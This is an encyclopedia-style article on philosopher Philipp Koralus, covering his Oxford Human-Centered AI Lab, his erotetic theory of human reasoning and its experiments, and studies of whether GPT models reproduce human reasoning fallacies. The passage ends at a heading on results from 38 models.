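# Philipp Koralus: career, theory of reasoning and work on AI

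## Career at Princeton and Oxford, and the founding of the Human-Centered AI Lab

Philipp Koralus is a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Oxford, where he is McCord Professor of Philosophy and AI and directs the Laboratory for Human-Centered AI, or HAI Lab. He is known mainly for the erotetic theory, a formal theory of human reasoning that he set out in the book *Reason and Inquiry* (2023). "Erotetic" means having to do with questions, and the theory's central claim is that people reason by raising questions and answering them as directly as they can. Since 2023 he has also worked on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and his colleagues have tested whether these models make the same reasoning mistakes as people, and he has argued that AI should help people inquire instead of steering their choices.

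### Posts from Princeton to Oxford

Koralus earned a joint doctorate in philosophy and neuroscience at Princeton University. According to HAI Lab, he was the first person to receive that degree. NDIAS's *Faculty Fellows* lists him as a residential fellow of the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study, in Indiana, for 2010–2011. His project there proposed an "open instruction theory" of sentences that report what someone believes or wants, of descriptions, and of the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen as facing either of two ways. He seems to have been looking for a single account of language and perception, though the project's title does not yet mention questions.

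Koralus next held a fellowship at Washington University in St. Louis, then moved to Oxford. The cognitive scientist Sunny Khemlani (2013) announced in April of that year, in *Congratulations to Professor Koralus!*, that Koralus had accepted a post there. As permanent posts at Oxford often do, it combined a university appointment (the Fulford Clarendon lectureship) with a tutorial fellowship, at St Catherine's College, which carries responsibility for teaching the college's students.

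Sources give this older post different titles. Khemlani wrote "University Lecturer". An old staff page of the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy, *Philipp Koralus*, has "Associate Professor in Philosophy of Mind", and the Institute for Ethics in AI, in its profile *Philipp Koralus*, describes him as a former "Fulford Clarendon Professor of Philosophy and Cognitive Science". All three titles refer to one position. Oxford retitled its university lecturers as associate professors at about the time he arrived, which would explain the change from the first title to the second. As for the third, either the post was renamed while he held it or the Institute has applied the present name to the earlier period. The Faculty's list for *St Catherine's College* gives his successor, Carlotta Pavese, as Fulford Clarendon Professor of Philosophy and Cognitive Science and as the college's Fulford Fellow and Tutor.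 Koralus remains at St Catherine's as a Fellow by Special Election.

Before HAI Lab, Koralus founded the Laboratory for the Philosophy and Psychology of Rationality and Decision (LPPRD, or "Leopard") at Oxford, which he introduced in the NDIAS Quarterly in 2014. At the time, Matthew Parrott, a postdoctoral fellow, was studying reasoning in mental illness, and Salvador Mascarenhas was about to join from New York University. Koralus expected mental disorder to be a key area of application, partly because disorders do not always make reasoning worse. He noted that patients with depression may resist certain biases better than other people do. He also warned that a company board that asks only whether to buy a firm will lose sight of everything else it might do with the money. He had applications in psychiatry, economics and politics in mind, but not in AI.

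In 2023, Koralus and four co-authors published an article in the *British Medical Journal* on hearing the patient's voice in healthcare that uses AI. One of the co-authors, Bill Fulford, was also a fellow of St Catherine's.

### The lab's launch and mission

The University announced the new lab and the new chair together in September 2024. The philosophy news site Daily Nous reported the news on 6 September in *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford*. Some sources give later launch dates because the celebrations came afterwards. St Catherine's College describes the lab as "launched that evening" in connection with a public lecture in October 2024, and the lab's main backer had planned a party for 15 November.

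HAI Lab is part of the Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the Faculty of Philosophy. Edward Harcourt, a philosopher who works on ethics and the philosophy of mind, directs the Institute. Koralus's lab is separate from the similarly named Human-Centred AI Group in Oxford's Department of Computer Science. It is also separate from the post held by the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, who is listed in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* as Head of Human Centred AI.

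In *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, the University of Oxford said the lab would eventually move to the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, a new building then due to open in autumn 2025. The Faculty of Philosophy now gives the Centre as its address, and the lab has presumably moved there too.

HAI Lab aims to close the gap between philosophy and AI, with a focus on reason, agency, autonomy and decentralization, and to bring philosophers and technologists together in the service of human flourishing. It pursues both aims through what it calls a philosophy-to-code pipeline, which turns concepts that philosophers have worked out into open-source software that anyone can run, inspect and change. The lab uses "human-centered" to mean that AI should enhance human intelligence rather than replace it, and that nobody can build such tools without understanding how human intelligence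 works, which is why a theory of human reasoning has a place in an AI lab.

The lab's founders argue that it is needed because universities keep the relevant skills apart. A project may begin as a philosophical idea and end as a program, but the idea and the program belong to different disciplines, so few people recognise them as one piece of work. The founders add that some claims about AI cannot be assessed without running computer experiments, and that philosophers must therefore "build to know".

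They cite as precedents Bertrand Russell, whose work on the nature of mathematical knowledge eventually led to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer, and Michael Bratman, whose account of practical reason the computer scientist Mike Wooldridge and others used to design software agents. Saul Kripke's work on necessity and Helen Nissenbaum's on privacy are further examples. These cases show that philosophy can influence engineering, but they are weaker support for a pipeline, since Russell was not trying to bring about a computer and nobody directed the development from his work to Turing's. HAI Lab will have to find out by trying whether a lab can produce such results deliberately, and within a few years rather than decades.

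### The Cosmos Institute and the money

Most of the public information about the lab's funding points to the Cosmos Institute, an American nonprofit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord that wants AI to promote human flourishing. In its launch post, the institute opposed both pessimists who want to pause AI and accelerationists who treat technology as an end in itself. It named reason, decentralization and human autonomy as its three pillars, drawing them from John Stuart Mill, Alexis de Tocqueville and Aristotle respectively. The post presented HAI Lab as the first of four initiatives, alongside a fellowship, a grants programme and a set of seminars and reading groups. It also said that America's founders had turned philosophy into law and that someone now had to turn it into code. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy repeated the comparison with law in *Launch of new Human-Centered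 AI Lab*.

Daily Nous reported that Cosmos funds the lab, while the University of Oxford used the word "supported". It is a little less clear who endowed the professorship. The chair bears McCord's name, and in the University's announcement McCord mentioned its endowment together with Cosmos's backing for the lab. This suggests that the money came from McCord or Cosmos, but the announcement does not say which, and it gives no sum for the chair or the lab.

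HAI Lab and the Cosmos Institute have several people in common. The institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* lists Koralus and his collaborator Vincent Wang-Maścianica as senior research fellows. McCord is affiliated with St Catherine's College and has spoken in the lab's seminar. Besides its director, HAI Lab lists thirteen associates and students, eight of whom are Cosmos Fellows.

The funding is relevant to Koralus's arguments about AI because Cosmos holds much the same views. All three of Cosmos's pillars appear among the four concepts in the lab's mission. Cosmos did not prompt his theory of reasoning, which he was publishing on ten years before Cosmos introduced itself to the public. But his 2014 account of the theory's possible uses mentions neither decentralization nor autonomy, so Cosmos could have influenced his interest in those. This is far from showing that Cosmos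 set his agenda, since donors often look for a scholar who already agrees with them, and the rise of chatbots after 2022 gave many philosophers reason to think about autonomy.

Little of the money seems to reach the lab's members through the lab itself. In its current call for applications, HAI Lab says that associate positions are unpaid and that it gives no financial support. Members get library access, a university email address and, when one is free, a desk. They join two working groups, one for philosophy ("Being and Doing") and one for engineering ("Making and Breaking"). In April 2026, the Mapping the Arts and Humanities entry *The Laboratory for Human-Centered AI (HAI Lab)* also listed the lab as active and as offering "unfunded fellowships".

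People who need an income can apply separately to the Cosmos Institute. According to its *Research & Fellowships*, the typical award is $75,000 a year for up to a year, plus travel costs and possibly extra computing power. HAI Lab stresses that neither a Cosmos award nor a place in Oxford guarantees the other. The lab was still recruiting in autumn 2026, with a deadline of 27 November.

### Members and what they bring

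Since the positions are unpaid, most members work or study elsewhere, and the lab is more like a network around Koralus than a laboratory with paid members. Bonny Jennings runs its administration, and the Institute's events and communications staff also support it.

Peter Danenberg, a senior software engineer at Google DeepMind, has the most experience building products. He wrote the basic reasoning loop that let Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, use outside tools, and he now leads early-stage development for its successor, Gemini. He and Peter Norvig also made Little PAIPer, a platform that teaches AI through Socratic dialogue, which makes him an obvious partner for the lab's teaching project.

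Joel Lehman came from machine-learning research at OpenAI and Uber. He is developing a theory of machine virtue, or how virtue ethics might extend to AI agents. In members' accounts that HAI Lab (2025) gathered, he argued that systems like ChatGPT now act as therapists, friends and teachers at great scale without the virtues those roles demand. He credited the philosophy group with improving his understanding of virtue.

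Tianyi Qiu studies what an AI system should be aligned to when the system itself changes what people want, a problem close to Koralus's interests. Qiu's candidate is reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Qiu previously did safety research at Anthropic and built ProgressGym, an open-source framework for studying moral progress in AI systems. As a Cosmos Fellow, Qiu is working on tools to help models find and resolve contradictions in their own reasoning, so that the models can help users do the same with their beliefs. Zhonghao He, another associate, is also trying to make reflective equilibrium a target for alignment.

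Ryan Othniel Kearns was the founding data scientist at Monte Carlo Data, a New York company, and is now a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, with interests in reasoning, decentralization and trust. Wang-Maścianica has the closest research tie to Koralus. He has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford, specialises in applied category theory (the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them) and formal linguistics, and co-wrote one of the studies of reasoning errors in language models. The lab lists him as a research scientist at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, but in November 2025 he described himself as co-founder of a start-up that had not yet made its work public. He said he had met his co-founder at a lab event.

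The remaining members range from Victor Karl Magnússon, a doctoral student who writes on democratic theory and trust in experts, to the artist Mat Dryhurst and the concert violinist Ji-Hae Park. The Institute for Ethics in AI now treats philosophy-to-code as a research area that extends beyond the lab. In *Philosophy to code*, the Institute includes in this area Raphaël Millière, who studies the cognitive capacities and limits of AI systems, and Theodor Nenu, who works on the philosophy of AI and cognitive science.

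### The lecture and the seminar

The Cosmos Lecture in Human-Centered AI, one of two annual events, takes place in the autumn term. Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist and Turing Award winner, gave the first in October 2024. He spoke about "educability", a proposed replacement for the vague notion of intelligence. It combines the abilities to learn from experience, to learn from other people, and to chain together what one has learned either way and apply it to a new situation.

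The Philosophy, AI, and Innovation Seminar runs in the summer term at St Catherine's. Koralus opened the 2025 series on 6 May with a talk on the "inquiry complex", his term for the set of questions that a serious view on a subject has to address. OxTalks, under *Dr Philipp Koralus*, also lists talks by Helen Nissenbaum, with Carina Peng of Apple, on privacy and by Ivan Vendrov of Midjourney on collective intelligence. On 3 June Chris Summerfield of Oxford and Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements on which people with opposed opinions might agree. A week later, according to OxTalks, under *Prof Philipp Koralus*, McCord and Bethanie Drake-Maples of Stanford spoke on AI and human autonomy. Peng had been one of the first Cosmos Fellows and Vendrov is one of Cosmos's founding fellows, so about half of the programme came from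 the funder's circle. Nissenbaum and Summerfield are established academics from outside it.

### Software for teaching philosophy

Danenberg, Koralus and Harcourt are working on an adaptive learning system to supplement the Oxford tutorial, a regular meeting at which one or a few students defend their written work before a tutor. They want to know whether a language model can take part in a joint, goal-directed search for truth and ask questions that help students reason through their own positions. HAI Lab mentions the system in its account of Danenberg's work but does not list it among its current projects, which suggests that it is at an early stage.

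In May 2026 the lab deposited a related tool, *Writing Anima*, in the University's research archive, with the code open to all. It is a text editor that criticises a draft from the standpoint of a chosen author. The documentation, *Writing Anima: A Philosophical Writing Counterpart*, uses Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* as its example. The user uploads the book, and the software splits it into chunks and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer find passages close in meaning. The user then chooses a language model, adds a draft and clicks "Think". Three to ten minutes later, comments appear in a column beside the text, with references that open the relevant passages of Parfit. The tool can use a model on a company's servers or, on a powerful enough computer, one that runs locally, so that the draft never has to leave the user's machine.

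Koralus's lab defends the design by appealing to its view of philosophy. HAI Lab's *Writing Anima* project description presents philosophy as slow thinking that can't be rushed, in which people engage with one person's view after another until they settle on their own. On this view, philosophy also proceeds through well-formed questions and attempts to answer them. The tool's waiting time and single-author standpoint fit well with thinking slowly and engaging with one person's view at a time. The links to the source text are perhaps the best feature, because a student can check a comment against what Parfit wrote. It is much harder to establish whether the comments resemble anything Parfit would have said. The documentation includes no trial of that, and no evidence that students write better essays with the tool.

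The third point, about questions, comes directly from the erotetic theory, and the lab's other listed projects draw on the same idea. One develops the inquiry complex for AI systems that seek knowledge. Another, PyETR, is a software package that computes the theory's predictions. *Humans In Humans Out* examines whether language models reproduce human patterns of reasoning, including fallacies.

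## The erotetic theory of reason and the evidence from human reasoning

People can do mathematics and science, yet they make mistakes in simple logic so regularly that psychologists can predict them. A theory that explains only the mistakes doesn't explain how anyone notices them. Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013) pointed out in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning* that formal logic can't fully explain this either, because people had to invent it. They could hardly have done so if their natural capacities gave them no way to reason correctly.

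The two authors wanted a single theory to solve both the "problem of failure" and the "problem of success". The erotetic theory of reason (ETR) explains both failure and success by people's habit of answering questions as directly as possible. This habit usually works well, but it causes errors when people settle on an answer before considering enough possibilities. They can correct these errors by asking more questions.

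### From interpretation to reasoning

Koralus first used the idea to explain how listeners understand speakers. He published the "open instruction theory" he had worked on at Notre Dame in Koralus (2012), *The open instruction theory of attitude reports and the pragmatics of answers*. It deals with sentences such as "Lois believes that Superman can fly", which may tell a listener only whom Lois's belief is about, or also that she thinks of him as a superhero and not as a reporter. Koralus argued that the words leave this open, and that listeners choose the reading that most fully answers the question they brought to the conversation.

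A year later, he and Mascarenhas applied the same idea to reasoning. They took from linguistics the view that a sentence with "or" raises the question of which part is true, and from psychology the view that people reason by building mental models, simple representations of how things might be. Their paper covered "and", "or", "not" and some uses of "if".

The book that followed, Koralus (2023), *Reason and Inquiry*, extends the theory to words like "all" and "some", to uncertainty and to decisions. The computer scientist Sean Moss co-wrote the chapters on these three, and Vincent Wang-Maścianica and Beau Mount also worked on the one about "all" and "some". In *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry*, published in the journal *Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Hoek (2023) explains that the theory describes what the mind computes and leaves open how the brain carries it out.

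### A hand of cards

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) introduces ETR with a problem about a hand of several cards. The hand contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It contains an ace. What, if anything, follows?

Most people answer that there is a queen. But the hand could consist of an ace, a king and a jack, with no queen. The king and jack make the "or" statement true, and the ace makes the other statement true. The answer is still wrong if "or" means "one pair or the other but not both", since this hand has only one complete pair.

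According to ETR, the statement with "or" gives the reasoner two alternatives, which are the possible situations to choose between:

- ace and queen
- king and jack

Each alternative contains only what the statement mentioned, so "king and jack" leaves open whether there is also an ace. The reasoner now wants to know which alternative is the real one. On learning that there is an ace, the reasoner looks for an alternative with an ace, finds "ace and queen", and discards "king and jack". The reasoner then drops the ace from "ace and queen" and concludes "queen".

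The mistake is to throw out "king and jack" merely because it did not mention an ace. Koralus and Mascarenhas suggest that people are so quick to do this because keeping several possibilities in mind takes effort and because an open question creates social pressure to answer it.

Suppose the reasoner had first asked whether there might be an ace in the king-and-jack case. ETR calls this step "inquiring", and it splits that case in two, so that there are now three alternatives:

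- ace and queen
- king, jack and ace
- king, jack and no ace

Learning that there is an ace now removes only "king, jack and no ace". Only one of the two remaining alternatives has a queen, so the reasoner can no longer conclude that there is a queen.

The theory also implies that some valid inferences should be harder than this invalid one. For example, someone told "John will come to the party, or Mary will" and then "John won't come" can validly infer that Mary will come. But "John won't come" matches neither alternative, so the reasoner adds it to both. In one alternative, John now both comes and doesn't come, and in the other, Mary comes and John doesn't. The reasoner must then remove the contradictory alternative, a further step that people may fail to take. Koralus and Mascarenhas cite experiments in which people accepted this valid inference less often than the fallacious kind. They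 also cite evidence that the inference is easier when "John won't come" is the first statement, because the reasoner can then reject "John will come" immediately.

### Erotetic equilibrium and the soundness theorems

A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if the reasoner would still reach it no matter what further relevant questions came up. "There is a queen" is not in equilibrium, because one further question is enough to make the reasoner drop it.

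Someone who infers "There is a king" from "If there is an ace, there is a king" and "There is an ace" would reach the same conclusion if they asked about the king beforehand. On ETR's usual reading, the "if" sentence gives the alternatives "ace and king" and "no ace", and learning that there is an ace leaves only "ace and king". Asking about the king beforehand would split "no ace" into a case with a king and a case without one, but the ace would rule out both.

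Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that this holds in general for the part of logic they covered. Their soundness theorem states that if a reasoner inquires about every basic statement in the premises just before accepting those premises, every conclusion the reasoner reaches is classically valid, meaning that it must be true if the premises are. Their completeness theorem states that a reasoner who can make suppositions, and who has no limits of time or memory, can reach every classically valid conclusion in this way.

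The book contains similar soundness results for its later subjects, where the standards are logic with "all" and "some", the laws of probability and, as Koralus puts it in *Reason and Inquiry*, rational choice as economists understand it.

These theorems show that a reasoner with the abilities ETR describes has a safe way to reason. Only experiments can show whether people have those abilities and how often they use them. Equilibrium prevents errors only in the step from premises to conclusion, so someone who starts from false premises can still be wrong.

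Reaching full equilibrium can also demand a lot of memory. If someone denies that A, B and C are all true, a reasoner can begin with three alternatives (not A, not B, not C), but asking a complete set of questions turns them into seven. Koralus and Mascarenhas say that people can keep at most five to seven alternatives in mind. They cite an experiment on sentences of this kind in which no participant could consistently list all the possibilities.

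One good question from a friend may be enough to expose a mistake. Hoek regards this as an advantage of the erotetic theory over other theories of fallacy. If people reasoned badly because they followed a bad rule, it would be hard to see how they could ever discover that the rule was bad, since they could use the rule to defend itself. Koralus calls this difficulty "Plato's problem".

There is some evidence that the right kind of question helps people reason better. Koralus and Mascarenhas cite studies in which people made fewer errors when researchers asked them why a conclusion might be wrong, but not when researchers asked why it was right. One explanation, based on ETR, is that the first question prompts people to look for possibilities they had overlooked, while the second leads them to repeat the steps they have already taken. But these studies predate the theory and were not designed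 to test it.

### Conditionals, probability and choice

The same account covers affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "If there is an ace, there is a king" and "There is a king" to "There is an ace". The alternatives are again "ace and king" and "no ace". Only "ace and king" mentions a king, so the reasoner discards "no ace". Asking whether there could be a king without an ace blocks the inference. The valid inference to a king and the fallacious one to an ace start from the same alternatives and use the same step, and differ only in whether further questions block them.

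In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The best-known example describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Most people judge that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. According to ETR, people treat the description of Linda as an answer to the question of which alternative is right, and the description fits the feminist bank teller better.

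Opportunity-cost neglect is the failure to consider what else one could do with one's money. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica describe people who imagine that they have saved some money for fun and can now buy an entertaining video. They are more likely to buy it when the alternative is described as not buying than when it is described as saving the money for other purchases, although the choice is the same. When the aim is fun, buying looks like the answer and not buying seems to offer no fun, until one asks what else the money could pay for. The company board in Koralus's 2014 warning makes the same mistake on a larger scale when it asks only whether to buy a firm.

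Koralus and Moss explain the decoy effect in a similar way. A magazine offers an online subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125 and both together for $125. Hardly anyone wants print alone, but including it makes more people choose the combination. The combination is obviously better than print alone, and Koralus and Moss argue that people treat this as if it settled which of the three is best.

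These explanations are less secure than the one for the cards. In the card problem, the word "or" supplies the alternatives. For Linda or the magazine, the theorist has to decide which alternatives people have in mind and in what order they consider the information. Even "if" requires a choice, since the book uses more than one reading of it to explain different results. Hoek notes that each example needs its own assumptions but still thinks that Koralus and his co-authors "are onto something". The resemblance between the fallacies is striking, but it is easier to explain results by choosing the alternatives afterwards than to predict them in advance.

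### Experiments on people

The card problem is a variant of one that the psychologists Clare Walsh and Philip Johnson-Laird published in 2004. In the original, participants were told that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. They were also told that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Hoek reports that about 90% of participants concluded that Jane is looking at the TV, which doesn't follow.

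The experiment was small, with 35 people aged 18 to 78 each judging 20 inferences on a computer by answering "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". But it included a useful comparison with problems in which the conclusion did follow. If the same person, Jane, is either kneeling by the fire or standing at the window, she can't be doing both, so learning that she is kneeling does rule out the window. For inferences of this form, participants said "yes" 84% of the time when the conclusion followed and 87% of the time when it didn't. They seem to have reasoned the same way in both cases, as ETR would lead one to expect.

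However, Johnson-Laird had already offered another explanation. According to his mental model theory, people picture the possibilities that a statement allows, but include only what is true in each and leave out what is false. Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999) used this theory to predict that people would find some invalid inferences compelling, and confirmed the prediction in three experiments. On this account, people in Jane's case match "kneeling by the fire" to the possibility that contains it and conclude that the rest of that possibility is also true.

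To tell the theories apart, Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, changed the order of the statements. People can't treat a statement as the answer to a question that hasn't come up yet, so if ETR is right, fewer people should make the mistake when "There is an ace" comes before the statement with "or". Matching should work equally well in either order.

They recruited two groups of 120 people online. Each person solved four problems of the ace-and-queen kind and four control problems, typing what they thought followed. One group saw the statement with "or" first and the other saw it second.

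| Order of the statements | People who made the predicted mistake, across four problems |
|---|---|
| Statement with "or" first | 90–94% |
| Statement with "or" second | 81–84% |

The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.04), and order had no significant effect on the control problems. When the "or" statement came first, only 13–14% of people drew an invalid conclusion on each control problem, so the participants were not simply careless. The mistake also occurred with cards, so it does not depend on having two statements about the same person, such as Jane.

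The result favours ETR, but the effect is small. If people took the statements strictly in order, ETR's default procedure would not produce the mistake when the ace came first, because they would add the ace to both pairs. Yet more than four in five people still made it. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these people mentally put the statements back into the usual order. They may be right, but the experiment gives no separate evidence of this.

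They also looked for similar mistakes with "some", such as concluding from "Some pilot writes poems" and "John is a pilot" that John writes poems. On ETR's account, "some pilot" raises the question of which pilot, and John looks like the answer. In a first test, about 30% of people accepted such conclusions, but the effect was clear only for the pilot problem, not for a similar one about a student who smokes. The researchers suspected that people's beliefs about how few students smoke had interfered.

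For the main experiment, they therefore used statements containing biological terms that participants were unlikely to know, such as "Some firmicute produces endospores". About 40% of the 977 participants made the predicted mistake, and significantly fewer did so when the statements came in reverse order. In *Illusory inferences with quantifiers* (2017), the same authors linked this result to work in linguistics that treats "some" like a question word.

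ETR also predicted a mistake that, as far as its authors knew, no other theory covered. It predicts that people told "John and Mary will come to the party, or Bill and Sue will" will wrongly infer "If John comes, Mary will come as well". In a very small online survey for the 2013 paper, all 20 participants made this inference, including the 13 who got every control problem right.

All these experiments varied the wording or order of the statements. None had participants ask the extra question that should undo the mistake, so the experiments support ETR's account of how reasoning fails more directly than its account of how it succeeds.

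### Rival explanations

Mascarenhas's own later work challenged the original theory. In the 2013 version of ETR, as in mental model theory, a statement picks out an alternative because the two share content. Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas (2022), in *Indirect illusory inferences from disjunction*, asked one group of people how strongly one statement depends causally on another. These ratings almost perfectly predicted a separate group's mistakes, whereas exact overlap in content did not explain them. For example, "The grass is wet" might lead someone to choose an alternative that mentions rain, although the two share no content. Sablé-Meyer and Mascarenhas concluded that all existing accounts, including ETR, needed substantial changes.

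Probability may offer a better way to explain how people choose between alternatives. In *Reasoning with alternatives as Bayesian confirmation*, Sablé-Meyer, Guerrini and Mascarenhas argue that people often pick the option that best explains the information they have, even if it is not the most probable one. The description of Linda supports "feminist bank teller" more strongly than "bank teller", even though the first can't be more probable. This account keeps ETR's alternatives but replaces matching with a measure of evidential support. Koralus might not object, since he and Mascarenhas wrote in 2013 that their theory and probabilistic ones could be combined, and perhaps had to be.

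A more serious challenge is that people may not be reasoning badly. Picat and Mascarenhas, in *Reasoning with linguistic alternatives under cognitive load*, discuss the possibility that the mistake comes from scalar implicature, where listeners read more into a sentence than it literally says. Someone who hears "an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack" may assume that the speaker would have mentioned an ace in the king-and-jack case if there could be one. On that reading, "There is a queen" does follow. Picat and Mascarenhas proposed testing this by giving people a second task at the same time to interfere with scalar implicature.

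Another way to test this is to remove the language, which Mascarenhas and his co-workers did by presenting the same logical problem entirely in pictures. People still made the mistake, but it was less tempting than in words. Interpretation thus seems to account for only part of the effect, which leaves room for ETR's explanation.

### Hoek's review

Hoek admires the range and central idea of *Reason and Inquiry*, and considers Koralus a pioneer of the view that questions, as well as information, shape thought. But Hoek is not persuaded that the book delivers a unified theory of all human reasoning. The model grows with each new subject, and by the chapters on "all" and "some" and on probability, single definitions fill half a page. Hoek thinks the theory's complexity grows far faster than the range of reasoning it covers, and that a simpler theory might have explained more.

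Hoek also finds the formal parts hard to follow and sometimes careless. Five different operations have nearly identical symbols, and one symbol appears in the chapter on probability before the book defines it. As a result, readers struggle to check many of the claims or try the model themselves. The lab's PyETR software should help with that, though it doesn't simplify the theory.

One of the errors was that the soundness theorem in Chapter 2 was not quite true as printed. The model includes a store of commitments, which holds the premises and any conclusions already reached. Chapter 2 allowed the reasoner to update on information from outside this store, and therefore to reach conclusions that the premises did not support. Hoek repaired the theorem with a clarification from Koralus that updating on anything outside the store should change nothing. Chapter 4 already restricts updates this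 way, so the error was a missing condition and did not undermine the central idea.

Hoek thinks part of the theory could survive even if the full model did not. If so many fallacies come from discarding alternatives too soon, people must have particular alternatives in mind at each stage of their reasoning and feel some pressure to choose between them. Hoek compares this to the philosopher Ben Holguín's view that guessing is a normal and often reasonable way to form beliefs.

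## Experiments on the reasoning errors of language models

If ETR is right that people reason well and badly by the same steps, a language model that learns those steps from human text should also learn the mistakes. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica expected this even if the training text contained far more good reasoning than bad, because a model could learn the fallacies from the good examples. If human mistakes came from separate, special-purpose shortcuts, a model trained mostly on sound reasoning would be less likely to reproduce them.

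### Sixty-one problems for three GPT models

In early 2023 the two authors tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 61 problems. The set, called ETR61, consists of the main examples in *Reason and Inquiry* with some new variations. It includes Linda, the magazine subscriptions and Wason's card task. In Wason's task, four cards show E, C, 4 and 5, and one must say which to turn over to check that any card with an E on one side has a 4 on the other. Most people leave out the 5, although an E on its back would break the rule.

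Many of the problems had already misled people in experiments. For others, there was only ETR's prediction of what people would say, so an answer that matches the theory does not always match a known human response.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica presented each problem in two ways. They gave a model the premises and asked what, if anything, followed, to see what conclusion it would produce. In a separate conversation, they offered the conclusion that ETR predicts and asked whether it followed, to see whether the model would endorse it.

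| Share of the 61 problems | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer produced | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Correct answer when offered a conclusion | 48% | 52% | 72% |
| ETR-predicted fallacy produced | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| ETR-predicted fallacy endorsed | 18% | 23% | 20% |

The models after GPT-3 produced significantly more of the predicted fallacies than GPT-3 did, but they did not endorse significantly more. GPT-4 produced significantly more of them than it endorsed. Producing a conclusion requires coming up with it and committing to it, whereas endorsing one only requires checking it, and GPT-4 had become much better at checking. People often make these mistakes even when they only have to check a conclusion, as in Walsh and Johnson-Laird's experiment. The finding that more advanced models make more human-like mistakes therefore applies only to conclusions the models produced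 themselves, and nearly all of that increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

In the same table, GPT-3 answered 44% of the problems incorrectly, and ETR had predicted about two in five of those errors. GPT-4 answered 36% incorrectly, and ETR had predicted nearly all of those errors. GPT-4 therefore committed more of the predicted fallacies, but fewer errors overall because the other kinds had almost disappeared. It may have come closer to human thinking, or it may have stopped giving irrelevant answers, which would leave only the mistakes that are hard to avoid.

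Some of GPT-4's wording resembles ETR's account. Given the original problem about Jane and Mark, it reasoned that since Jane was kneeling by the fire, the first part of the "or" statement had to be true, so she was also looking at the TV. It also made the card mistake when the "or" statement came first but not when the order was reversed, though the authors reported this for only one problem.

### Prompts that raise further questions

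If people make these mistakes because they have asked too few questions, a prompt that raises more questions should help a model avoid them. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested this on the problems where each model had made the kind of mistake that ETR explains most directly. In one prompt, they asked the model only to reason step by step. In the other, they asked it to list the premises, turn each into a question, treat the questions as possible alternatives, and then reason step by step while keeping track of them.

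With GPT-3.5, the question-raising prompt prevented 14 of 17 fallacies, while the simpler prompt prevented only 4. With GPT-3, each prevented 4 of 8. With GPT-4, the most capable of the three models, the question-raising prompt prevented 7 of 19 and the simpler one prevented 8. The extra questions therefore helped only GPT-3.5. The authors retested only problems that the models had got wrong, so they could not tell whether the prompt would also have made some correct answers wrong.

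Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), who work outside Oxford, have since built a more elaborate version of the idea, *NeuReasoner*. It guides a model through a problem with six kinds of prompt based on ETR, such as prompts to break a question into smaller ones or reopen an inquiry, and four prompts inspired by networks in the brain. On a set of psychological tasks, Qwen3 models did better on average with this method than without it, but they still struggled with tasks about risk and uncertainty. The method needed 11 to 39 calls to the model for each decision. Giving the models as many calls without the special prompts recovered only part of the benefit on most tasks, so the prompts seem to matter. But the results are weak evidence about ETR in particular, because the method always combines the ETR prompts with the brain-inspired ones.

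### PyETR and the problem generator

ETR61 was small, and some of its problems were famous enough for the models to have seen them in training. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggested that a computer implementation of ETR could generate as many new problems as researchers wanted, and PyETR is now such an implementation. HAI Lab's *Credits and Copyright* names Koralus as project lead, Sean Moss as technical lead and Mark Todd as development lead, and lists the Cosmos Institute among the funders.

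PyETR calculates the conclusion that ETR predicts from a set of premises. The user enters each premise as a "view", which lists the alternatives and marks which terms are at issue, and the program applies ETR's steps to these views. HAI Lab's *Overview* explains that two logically equivalent views can lead to different conclusions.

For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because the second alternative could be the true one and Sally could still have a king. In unpublished data, 60% of people said that it did follow, a mistake that PyETR predicts.

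PyETR can't process English, however, so someone has to translate the premises and decide which terms are at issue. ETR has no rule for this. In the example, the repetition of "ace" and "king" suggests which terms they are.

In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (2025), Richardson, Kearns, Moss, Wang-Maścianica and Koralus used PyETR for a much larger test. Their software, deposited at Oxford as *ETR Case Generator* (2025), starts with simple patterns from the book, including the card mistake. It changes them at random, for instance by negating a statement or adding an alternative, and combines the results into a list of premises. The team kept a problem only if its premises contained 4 to 11 basic statements and ETR predicted a single, definite conclusion that did not follow from them.

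They generated 383 such problems and put them into English using 12 mostly fantastical settings, so that the models could not rely on memory or background knowledge. In one, an alchemist knows that either cosmic dust transmutes things and vital mercury bends time, or the dust grants immortality and the mercury affects spirits. The alchemist also knows that the dust grants immortality. It is tempting to conclude that the mercury affects spirits, which is the same mistake as in the card problem.

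### Results from 38 models

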